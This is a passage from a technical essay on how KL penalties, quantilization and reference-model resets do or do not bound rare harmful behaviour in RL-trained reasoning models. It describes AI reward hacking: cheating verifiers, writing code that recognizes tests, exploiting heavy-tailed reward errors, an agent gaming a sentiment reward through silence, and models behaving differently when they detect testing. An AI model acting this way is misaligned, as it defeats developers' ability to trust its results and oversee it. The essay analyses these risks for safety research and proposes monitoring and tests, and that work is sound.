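where $\pi_q$ is the quantilizer and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the trusted policy. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) puts the result, a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times as much as the trusted policy on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. Counting a catastrophe as a cost of 1 and anything else as 0 turns this into a bound on probability. If the trusted policy causes a catastrophe once in a million responses, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000.

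The bound holds even if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1%. A maximizer has no such protection, because it always takes the action with the highest estimated reward, even if that action is catastrophic. The online post *When to use quantilization* explains why Taylor's bound is the best available. An unknown harm might come entirely from the action whose probability rose by the largest factor, so any guarantee depends on the largest ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference. Among policies with the same largest ratio, the quantilizer earns the most estimated reward. The ratio can be very large for a policy that settles on a single action, and entropy collapse moves reasoning models toward such policies.

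The filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed, is a quantilizer whose $q$ is the reference model's success rate. If the reference model succeeds a quarter of the time, no response becomes more than four times as likely. With 0/1 rewards and a small penalty, the ideal policy is close to the filtered model, so the safety argument would work well if training reached that ideal. The argument gets weaker on harder problems. At a success rate of one in a million, a response can become a million times as likely, so the bound on a catastrophe that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model is 100%.

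MIRI warns that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of trusted distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition matters when a policy quantilizes each token separately. If it discards only the worst 1% of choices at every token ($q=0.99$), the probability of a particular 8,000-token response can rise by a factor of $(1/0.99)^{8000}$, or about $8\times10^{34}$. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequential decisions with an unknown penalty added to the reward, and gives an efficient algorithm. It covers settings with a finite set of states, and for a language model each possible text so far would be a separate state.

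The guarantee also covers only hidden harms. *When to use quantilization* notes that if an action's hidden effects could be extremely good as well as extremely bad, only copying the trusted policy exactly has a guarantee. A quantilizer might stop taking a rare action whose benefits the reward leaves out.

### The KL bound on rare events

The KL penalty in RL applies to the average logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. It doesn't cap the ratio for each response, so one kind of response can become vastly more likely if the rest change little.

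Let $e$ be the probability of a catastrophe under the reference model, $p$ its probability under the trained policy, and $d$ the KL divergence of the policy from the reference. Sorting all responses into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" discards detail, and discarding detail can never increase a KL divergence. So

$$d\;\ge\;p\ln\frac{p}{e}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-e}.$$

The right-hand side equals $p\ln\frac1e+(1-p)\ln\frac1{1-e}$ minus the entropy of a yes/no event with probability $p$. That entropy is at most $\ln 2$, and the term with $1-e$ is never negative. Dropping that term and rearranging gives

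$$p\;\le\;\frac{d+\ln 2}{\ln(1/e)}.$$

For $e=10^{-6}$, the denominator is 13.8. A policy 1 nat from the reference could cause a catastrophe in up to 12% of its responses, and a policy 10 nats away in up to 77%. At 13.1 nats the bound reaches 100%.

Better algebra wouldn't tighten the bounds much. Solving the original inequality exactly gives 9.5% and 76%, and a policy can reach either figure by making the catastrophe that likely and keeping all other responses in their original proportions.

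The table compares KL with other limits on a policy. Each limit is just loose enough to allow a 0.01-quantilizer, and the last column shows the worst that any policy within the limit could do. The chi-squared divergence is the average probability ratio over the trained policy's responses, minus 1. Total variation distance is the total probability moved from some responses to others.

| What is limited | Limit | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe |
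|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio of every response | 100 | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Total variation distance | 0.99 | 99% |

KL does badly here because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. Raising a probability from one in a million to 38% multiplies it by 380,000, but the natural logarithm of 380,000 is only about 13.

### Long responses

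In the earlier examples, a policy drifted from its reference by 0.01 nats per token, which adds up to 80 nats over a response of 8,000 tokens. For a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference, the formula then gives an upper bound of 5.8 on the policy's probability of causing it, which rules nothing out. At that rate of drift, the bound stops being useful after about 1,300 tokens. To keep the probability below 1%, the whole response could diverge by only about 0.08 nats, or 0.00001 nats per token. At 80 nats, the bound would keep the probability below 50% only if the reference's probability were under about $10^{-70}$, which no test could establish.

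The KL penalty doesn't force the divergence to stay small either. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the trained policy does at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective. Then its penalty, $\beta d$, can't exceed the reward it gained, which is at most 1, so $d$ is at most $1/\beta$. That allows 25 nats at DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, 1,000 nats at DeepSeek-R1's 0.001, and 10,000 nats at the 0.0001 that NVIDIA used. The bound on catastrophe would rule out nothing unless β were above about 0.076, and even at β = 1 it would only keep the probability below about 12%.

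A fixed reference with the small β values used in reasoning recipes therefore never gave a formal guarantee for long responses. Such models may still be safe, since most of the 80 nats may come from changes in wording and length, and the reward may give the policy no reason to do anything catastrophic. But confidence in their safety has to rest on evidence about what they do, not on their distance to the reference.

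One could try to restore a useful bound by ignoring the reasoning and comparing only the commands the two models run. This divergence can't be larger than the one that includes the reasoning, and it may be much smaller. But it is hard to estimate, because the probability of a command is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it.

### When the reference only imitates a trusted policy

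The calculation so far assumes that the reference model is safe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) questions this assumption. Developers might trust certain people to avoid catastrophe, but a language model only predicts what people would write, and a good prediction can still give some probability to things those people would never do.

For example, suppose a person would never send a certain email, and the model that imitates them sends it 0.1% of the time. The imitation is close, since the person's behaviour is only 0.001 nats from the model's. If RL raises the probability of sending the email to 10%, the trained policy is 0.37 nats from the imitator, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

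The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. An ideal imitator is uncertain what the person would do there, so it assigns some probability to many behaviours, and more to simple ones. RL can then amplify a simple behaviour that earns high reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can wait for some simple event that has never happened before and follow a nearly reward-maximizing policy from then on, with limited total divergence from the imitator. The divergence depends on the length of the computer program needed to describe the switch, at about 0.69 nats per bit, so a switch that takes 20 bits to describe adds at most 14 nats, however long the agent continues afterwards.

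More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

The theorem assumes an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and favours short programs, which no real model does. It also shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral without this additional training played the student. The agent's reward was a small sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies sounded.

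They first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but either the reward outweighed it or it stopped the agent from learning. They then built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the 256-token conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, which was worth half a point. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral also predicted silence. With 10 nats, the agent moved in the same direction with less success. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and rated the untrained model above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

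A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the agent is probably further from real teachers than from the reference model. They found that longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of silent replies, despite the lower divergence per token. They therefore recommend that developers track total KL instead of KL per token. The 80 nats in the earlier calculation are four times the larger budget in this experiment.

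The evidence is limited to one task and six agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that earned much less reward than the others, and the resulting behaviour, silence, is not catastrophic. The experiment does support the central mechanism: a policy can diverge from the reference model once to switch to a simple behaviour, then continue that behaviour with almost no further divergence.

Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL to some alternatives. If a catastrophe is impossible under the reference, it stays impossible under any policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference. Under a limit on total variation distance, only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, even if the reference perfectly imitates the trusted people.

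The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference, a "pessimistic" imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With high probability the set includes an accurate model, in which case the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the person. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the probability that is left over. Nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model, and an agent held this close to human behaviour may be much less capable than it could be.

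Reasoning models start further from the ideal of a trusted reference. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model, which imitates internet text in general rather than a group of trusted people. Anchoring to a reference model also preserves its faults. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if the starting model sometimes produces bad outputs, so does the optimal policy under a KL penalty, and lowering their probability below that policy's level reduces the penalized reward.

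### Over-optimization and heavy-tailed errors

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how a KL penalty performs when the reward is flawed. They trained policies on a simple reward model, scored them with a better one, and measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the starting model. As the divergence grew, the better reward model's score rose and then fell. According to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), they also found that adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve that score.

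That 2026 paper reports the same pattern with a language model as the judge. It trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and then evaluated the resulting policies with a stronger judge. They exploited the weaker judge to a similar degree at every weight.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can exploit a reward while staying extremely close to its reference if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. In that case, very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

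Suppose the chance that the reward overstates a response's value by more than $t$ points is $1/t^2$. Under the reference, errors above 1,000 points occur once in a million responses and average 2,000 points. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses gains about 2 points on average, at a KL divergence of 0.006 nats. A policy that raises the frequency of errors above a million points from one in a trillion to one in a million gains the same 2 points at a divergence of 0.000013 nats. By favoring even rarer, larger errors, a policy can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence, while nearly all its responses, and therefore its usefulness, stay the same.

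Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can raise the optimal policy's true value without limit if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of a response's true value, and that value has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. An automated search found token sequences with higher scores, but these were so improbable that using one in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the reference model and raise the average score by only 0.02 points. Because Gao and colleagues still saw quality fall, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models are not independent of quality.

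A 0/1 verifier can't make errors of unlimited size, so this objection doesn't apply to most reasoning recipes. It could apply to graded rewards such as the speedup in the Kevin project. Capping the reward would prevent the problem but can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would stop trying to avoid very large losses.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a different weakness in verifiers that accept every correct response and some wrong ones. It proves that no method that relies only on the training record, including the verifier's scores, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking fewer correct responses, because the record would look identical if the correct responses and the accepted errors swapped places. The same limit applies to a KL penalty.

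The soft-optimization argument gets around this only by assuming that the reference model rarely cheats, which isn't in the record. That assumption has to be checked, and Moya and colleagues propose doing so directly, by auditing some accepted responses for correctness and using the results to correct the training update. In their tests, including one on a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses.

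Ackermann and colleagues penalize the size of the gradient rather than emphasizing distance from the reference model. This steers training toward policies whose reward doesn't change sharply with small changes in the weights. They report that it worked better than a KL penalty in several settings, including maths with rule-based rewards, where it kept the policy from focusing too much on format. It may be a better defence against ordinary reward hacking, but it gives no bound on rare events.

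### Penalizing visited states instead of actions

A small change in each action can lead to very different outcomes over time. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the example of a simulated insulin controller for people with diabetes, whose reward puts too much weight on the drug's cost. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to a safe policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. The paper proposes penalizing the difference between the situations that the two policies reach, measured with the chi-squared divergence instead of KL.

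Their theorem assumes that the reward used in training and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ on the reference policy's behaviour. If training improves the proxy by $g$ standard deviations and the chi-squared divergence is $\chi^2$, the true reward improves by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

standard deviations. With $r=0.8$, $g=2$ and $\chi^2=4$, the guaranteed improvement is 1 standard deviation. At $\chi^2=25$ the formula gives −1.25, so the true reward might have fallen.

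They tested this in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and on a chatbot with a learned reward. The table shows each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
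| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalizing visited states is the same as penalizing actions, so the last column compares only the two divergences. In the chatbot test, the ordinary KL penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without it, which conflicts with the results from the language model judge. A strong enough penalty can always prevent reward hacking by keeping the policy almost identical to the reference, so the penalty is useful only if some weight prevents hacking and still lets the policy improve. The chatbot's improvement over the reference was small.

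*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether a penalty on visited states could be weighted to rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and a policy that exploited the reward. The tests used four small gridworlds, and in many cases no weight produced this ranking. No weight can do so when the exploiting policy earns more reward than the policy trained on the true reward and is no further from the starting policy.

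The proposal matters more for reasoning models that run commands or browse the web, where a few unusual actions can lead to situations the reference model would almost never reach. But the per-step problem resembles the per-token one, because a KL divergence summed over every action in an episode also limits how differently the policy can behave in the states it reaches. Chi-squared divergence doesn't make long responses any easier to cover. A policy with a KL divergence of 80 nats from its reference has a chi-squared divergence of at least $5\times10^{34}$, so any limit tight enough to be informative would rule out that much drift.

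## What removal and resets do to those safety arguments

The soft-optimization argument assumes that the reference model is trustworthy and that training changes it only to a limited degree. Removing the KL penalty undermines the second assumption, because no other term in the objective limits the total change. Resetting the reference undermines the first, because the new reference is a model that training has already altered. How much either change matters depends on how much protection a fixed reference gave.

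### A fixed reference and a tiny penalty

With 0/1 rewards, the ideal penalized policy multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. If $q$ is the reference model's success rate on a prompt, that factor is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\frac{1}{q+(1-q)\,e^{-1/\beta}}.$$

It is below $1/q$ at any positive β and approaches $1/q$ as β shrinks. Wrong responses become less likely. So for any set $H$ of harmful responses,

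$$\pi^*(H)\;\le\;\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(H)}{q}.$$

This is the quantilizer's bound, except that the prompt's difficulty, rather than the developer, sets $q$. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues estimate $q$ for each prompt as part of the training method in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025). The bound also holds for a forward KL penalty, which is closer to what GRPO usually computes, because correct responses keep their reference proportions under that penalty too.

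The probability of a harmful behaviour rises by the full factor only if the behaviour always passes the verifier. If the behaviour is independent of passing, its probability doesn't change, so an accident that happens once in a million responses stays that rare. The bound therefore matters mostly for harmful behaviour that helps to earn the reward, such as cheating.

Suppose the reference model cheats successfully in one of every 10,000 responses to every problem. The table shows how common cheating becomes in the filtered model (the small-β limit of the ideal policy) as honest solutions get rarer.

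| Honest success rate of the reference | Largest increase in any response's probability | Share of cheats in the filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 0.04% |
| 1% | 99 times | 1% |
| 0.1% | 909 times | 9% |
| 0.01% | 5,000 times | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 9,901 times | 99% |

In the last row, honest solutions have a probability of $10^{-6}$ and cheats $10^{-4}$, so 99% of the successes are cheats. The inequality still holds, but its upper limit on cheating is also 99%. Most people would call a reference model that cheats once in 10,000 attempts trustworthy, and the resulting policy is only 9.2 nats away from it.

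On such a prompt the penalty even favours cheating, because a policy that always cheats is 9.2 nats from the reference, while one that always solves the problem honestly is 13.8 nats away. Cheats are also sampled more often. In 100,000 responses from the reference, a developer would expect about ten cheats and 0.1 honest solutions, so RL would probably reinforce cheating many times before an honest solution appeared.

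The bound also holds only for the ideal policy, which a trained network may not reach. Kruszewski and colleagues note that as β shrinks, the reward dominates the gradient, so training becomes more like plain reward maximization and tends to concentrate on a few correct responses. This concentration breaks the bound even if every response is correct. In Dymetman's example, the reference succeeds half the time, so no response should become more than twice as likely, but a policy that always gives the second response makes it 4.5 times as likely.

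Kruszewski and colleagues propose training directly toward the filtered model, with a divergence that developers can set anywhere between forward and reverse KL. They tested this on proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Versions near forward KL solved more problems within 256 attempts than the other methods tested, though they tend to leave more probability on wrong responses. The experiment measured how many theorems the models could prove but not how much any response's probability rose, so it doesn't show that the trained models obeyed the bound.

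### Prompts outside training

The bound also applies only to prompts on which the reward and the penalty both act, but training changes behaviour on prompts not used in training as well.

Cheng and colleagues derive how this happens in their model, where a policy picks a strategy and then carries it out. A strategy's probability on a new prompt is its original probability on that prompt, multiplied by the factor by which training changed its probability on each training prompt. Factors from training prompts that are more similar to the new one count for more. As the penalty approaches zero, only the strategies that worked on the most training prompts survive, again weighted by similarity.

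For example, suppose a new coding task resembles 100 training tasks equally. An honest method worked on 70 of them, and writing code that recognizes the tests worked on all 100. Under their formula, the policy would always use the second strategy on the new task, even if the original model used it there only once in a million attempts. The original success rate on the new task doesn't affect the result, so dividing by it gives no protection. This result depends on a simplified model in which, among other things, the training prompts share no features.

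Their experiments suggest that such side effects are hard to predict from the training data alone. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with RL on the same 48,000 maths problems, and on many tasks outside maths the two models' scores moved in opposite directions.

### No penalty

At β = 0, every policy that always passes the verifier is optimal, including one that always gives the same harmful response. Suppose the reference succeeds half the time and gives a particular harmful response that passes the verifier once in a million attempts. With a small penalty, the optimal policy could at most double that response's probability. Without the penalty, a policy that gives the response every time is also optimal, even though this makes the response a million times more likely than under the reference. Kruszewski and colleagues write that in this case "no safeguard remains to preserve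 diversity", and the safety bound disappears for the same reason.

The starting point still limits what a real run is likely to learn, because RL can only reinforce responses that it samples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training sampled about 5.3 million responses. If probabilities didn't change during training, a response with a one-in-a-million chance would appear about five times, and one with a one-in-a-billion chance would have about a 0.5% chance of appearing. This protects against isolated, very rare behaviours, but it isn't a strict bound, because updates on common responses change the same weights that produce the rare ones. For example, a model could first learn a mild form of cheating that it samples often, which could make a more harmful form likely enough to sample.

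RL also seems to stay fairly close to its starting point without being forced to. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which RL tended to find solutions to a new task that were near the original policy in KL divergence. Forgetting of earlier skills was closely correlated with this divergence ($R^2=0.96$). But this is an average tendency, and a model can still move a lot. Lambert also plots a run on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 with β = 0, in which the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated over about a million sampled responses. He calls this a healthy shape for a training run.

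Small steps and clipping limit each update but not the total change over many updates. Suppose every update changes the policy by at most 0.001 nats, measured from the policy just before it. An event with a one-in-a-million probability could reach 50% after about 36 such updates if all of them pushed in the same direction. The steps would add up to 0.036 nats, but the final policy would be 6.2 nats from the original. Real updates don't all push in the same direction, so training usually moves far more slowly than this.

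Early stopping limits the number of updates, but 36 updates is a tiny fraction of a normal run, such as R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. Developers also tend to stop when validation scores peak, so a harmful behaviour that raises those scores would encourage them to continue.

Recent recipes rely even more on limits of this kind. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the KL penalty to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. The instabilities were worse in tasks with more than ten turns and absent in those with fewer than five.

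Newer methods aimed at this problem skip the update for tokens whose probability has moved too far from its value under the sampling policy. This may make training on long tasks more stable, but for the safety argument it amounts to resetting the reference after every batch.

### Why trust doesn't carry over to a new reference

After a developer resets the reference, the safety argument can no longer rely on evidence that the original model almost never cheats, because the new reference is a checkpoint that has been rewarded for hundreds of steps for passing a verifier. MIRI describes a quantilizer's protection as coming from the trusted distribution, in which perverse strategies are so unusual that the agent is unlikely to choose them. RL can make a perverse strategy common, and after a reset, later policies that use it no longer count as unusual.

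In the hard problem above, the filtered model cheats 99% of the time. If it becomes the reference, the penalty no longer discourages cheating, and an always-honest policy is penalized by 4.6 nats. A reset can help if the developer also repairs the verifier, because honest solutions would make up about 1% of the reference's responses instead of 0.0001%, and RL would therefore find them much sooner. But any other habits the model learned along with cheating would remain in the reference.

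Resets can also hide how far the policy has moved from the original model. Suppose a harmful event has a probability of $10^{-6}$ in the original model, 0.01 at the first reset and 0.5 after the next stage. Counting only this event, the KL divergence is 0.08 nats for the first stage and 1.61 for the second, which add up to 1.7, but the final policy is 6.2 nats from the original model. The gap is wider when the event's original probability is lower. If it started at $10^{-12}$, the stages would add up to 1.8 nats and the final policy would be 13.1 nats from the original model.

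A strict limit on each stage doesn't prevent this. The table shows how likely a one-in-a-million event could become, at most, if each stage stayed within 0.1 nats of its own reference.

| Stage | Highest probability of the event | KL from that stage's reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 8.7% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 44% | 0.1 | 5.4 |
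| 5 | 66% | 0.1 | 8.5 |

A single stage with a fixed reference and a limit of 0.5 nats, the sum of the five limits, would keep the event's probability at or below 5.1%.

This is because KL divergences don't add up the way distances do. In the earlier email example, which was an extreme case, a policy close to an imitator diverged infinitely from the person being imitated. In a chain of resets with responses of limited length, the divergence from the original model stays finite if each stage's divergence is finite, but it can be many times the sum of the stages' divergences.

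If each stage caps how much any response's probability can grow, the whole run is capped too, but at the product of the stages' caps. If each stage can make a response at most 100 times as likely, a one-in-a-million response could reach 100% after three stages. With a cap of 2, it would take 20 stages. DeepSeek used 26 references in turn when it trained R1-Zero.

That is the worst case, and the factors don't build up this way if the verifier stays the same and training reaches the ideal policy in proportion to the reward. Suppose the first stage raises the success rate from 1% to 50%, which makes each correct response 50 times as likely, and the second raises it to 100%, which doubles that likelihood. The total factor is 100, the same as a single stage with the original reference would allow. This matches the earlier result that resets with an unchanged reward act like a weaker penalty.

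The ideal no longer holds when the reward changes or when training alters behaviour that doesn't affect the score. If the second stage adds a check that only 1% of the first stage's responses pass, a harmful response that passes both stages can become up to 100 times as likely as it was after the first. NVIDIA's runs changed the reward, the data and the number of responses between resets. The next stage's penalty also doesn't count a habit that the policy picked up by accident in the previous stage, so further accidental changes can build on it.

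### The case that little was lost

For long responses, developers who drop the KL penalty or reset the reference lose no formal guarantee about rare events, because the KL bound was already too loose to rule anything out at the β values that reasoning recipes use. They may still lose some protection for ordinary behaviour. Some penalties visibly slowed entropy collapse or preserved other skills, and they might also help preserve behaviour that matters for safety, but nobody has measured whether they do.

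A second reply is that improving the reward does more good than keeping the penalty. Lambert argues that the penalty now plays a smaller role because verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models. There is also some evidence from learned rewards. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared policies trained with and without a KL penalty. The penalized policy did much better with an ordinary reward model, but a policy trained without the penalty resisted reward hacking when the reward model was fine-tuned to be pessimistic. The paper adds that a KL penalty can be too cautious because it rules out good policies far from the reference.

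In the hard-problem example, honest solutions have a probability of $10^{-6}$, so reducing the probability of successful cheats from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ still leaves half of the successes as cheats. To bring that share down to 1%, the developer has to reduce the probability of successful cheats to $10^{-8}$. Harder problems therefore need a better verifier, and one that is good enough for school maths may be far too weak for open research problems. Lean comes closer to this standard than a program that compares final answers, because it checks the proof itself.

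For many goals no such checker exists. In the comments on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, an online post, one commenter thought the ideal approach was to capture what people care about more accurately and then optimize that. Another doubted that people would ever be able to give good enough feedback on a task as complex as telling the truth, and saw staying close to existing data as an important protection against bad feedback. The second commenter also noted that the KL penalty is a principled choice if the goal is a model that predicts the world well, because the result is a conditioned version of the original predictor.

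People disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. Better checking is likely to help more than an anchor at β = 0.001 when a maths problem has an exact answer. The anchor would be more useful for an agent that works unsupervised on tasks nobody can check, because the reward can't be trusted there, but the developer would need a much stronger anchor than current recipes use.

Testing each checkpoint may also limit the rate of harmful responses more tightly than anchoring the policy to a reference model. If testers examine 10,000 responses and find no harmful one, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03% on prompts of that kind. If the reference's rate is one in a million, the policy would have to stay within 0.0014 nats of it over the whole response for KL to guarantee the same limit. The developer would also have to know the reference's rate, and confirming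 one in a million takes about three million clean responses, far more than the 10,000 used to test the trained model directly.

Tests cover only the prompts and kinds of harm that the testers thought of. A model might also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. The ideal filtered policy limits every response to a prompt, including harmful ones nobody anticipated. That is the main reason to want an anchor even if tests are good, but this protection depends on training coming close to the ideal.

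### What developers could do

#### Logging the distance from the original model

A developer can measure the divergence from the original model without penalizing it, as in the OLMo-2 run that Lambert plots. The training code scores some of the sampled responses under both models and adds up the differences in log-probability. According to Lambert, practitioners already watch this divergence because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. If the recipe resets its reference model, the code still has to measure this divergence against the original model.

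An average can't reveal rare harms, however. An event that goes from one in a million to 1% adds about 0.08 nats, too little to notice beside 80 nats of changes in wording. The largest divergences at single tokens may be more informative. In Cohen and colleagues' silence experiment, the agent with the larger budget also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Most of the divergence from that switch came at the start, as it did with the switch to silence. Reviewers might find where a policy switches to a new behaviour by reading the text around such spikes in the log, though this is an inference, not a tested method. A behaviour that grows through many small changes would produce no spike.

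#### A budget for total divergence

A developer could also limit the total distance from the original model, as Cohen and colleagues did with their fixed budgets. Lambert describes a much older, looser version, in which the first project to apply RLHF to language models chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β to reach it. The controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. It could change β by at most 2% per update, so doubling β took at least 35 updates.

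That controller has a target distance from the reference, and it weakens the penalty whenever the policy is closer than that. To turn the controller into a safety limit, a developer would let β rise above its normal value but never fall below it. In a recipe with resets, the ordinary penalty could use the recent reference while the controller measured the distance from the original one. This combination is again an inference, not a published recipe.

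A KL limit tight enough to guarantee safety would prevent the model from learning to solve hard problems. To always solve a problem that the reference solves 1% of the time, a policy must diverge from it by at least 4.6 nats, and that much divergence is enough to raise the probability of a catastrophe from one in a million to 38%. A looser limit can serve only as a warning. If the limit applies to the average over prompts, a policy can also stay close to the reference on easy problems and move far from it on a few others.

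#### Testing before a reset

Current reset criteria measure capability. The validation set in *Scaling Up RL* covered maths, coding, science, instruction following and graph colouring, and Huang and colleagues used AIME 2024. A model that has started to cheat could be the best candidate by either standard, especially if its cheating also earns credit on the validation problems.

Developers could add a safety check before each checkpoint becomes the reference, though this is a suggestion and not an established practice. They would test the checkpoint on programming tasks with hidden tests, harmful requests it should refuse, and tasks where it could do damage with real tools, then compare the results with the original model's. If the checkpoint did worse, they would keep the old reference, or return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the reward. Testing 10,000 responses at each of 26 references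 would take 260,000 responses, about 5% of the number sampled to train R1-Zero.

Unlike a limit on KL, such a check doesn't weaken as resets accumulate, because it tests the checkpoint itself rather than its distance from the previous one. But the developer needs fresh tests, because choosing among many checkpoints with the same test favours those that happen to pass it, however they behave elsewhere.

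#### A penalty on other prompts

Finally, a developer could apply the penalty only to prompts outside the training task. The policy could then change freely on maths and code, while the penalty would keep it close to the original model on prompts where the original behaviour is worth keeping, such as harmful requests that the model already refuses. The reference for these prompts would never be reset. The reward doesn't act directly on them, so it opposes the penalty less. Cheng and colleagues' analysis is a reason to do this, since behaviour on such prompts can change even when training never uses them.

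CoKL is a published working example with a different goal, which was to keep a model's maths ability while it learned to chat. Its results give some idea of how much extra data and how strong a penalty the approach needs. Raising the number of penalized maths prompts per step from 8 to 16 improved retention substantially, and going to 32 added little more. The model lost more maths ability with β at 0.1 than at higher values, and a β of 10 restricted its learning on chat, so CoKL uses 1. This is a thousand times DeepSeek-R1's value, but CoKL's loss has a different form, so the two values are hard to compare.

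Their conditioned penalty would be a poor choice for refusals, because it ignores the total success rate. If a model's refusal rate fell from 99% to 50% and it still phrased its refusals the same way, the exact penalty would be zero, while an ordinary forward KL would be about 0.64 nats. In their experiments, adding a term that penalizes a drop in the total success rate gave no consistent gain in maths retention and lowered the chat scores. Refusals may still need such a term, because a developer would care about the total refusal rate, not the variety of wording.

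This remedy also protects only the behaviour that its prompts cover. A model could keep refusing every harmful request in the penalized set and still learn to delete files that get in its way during long coding tasks. The developer would need penalized prompts that resemble those tasks, and on those prompts the penalty would again compete with the reward.
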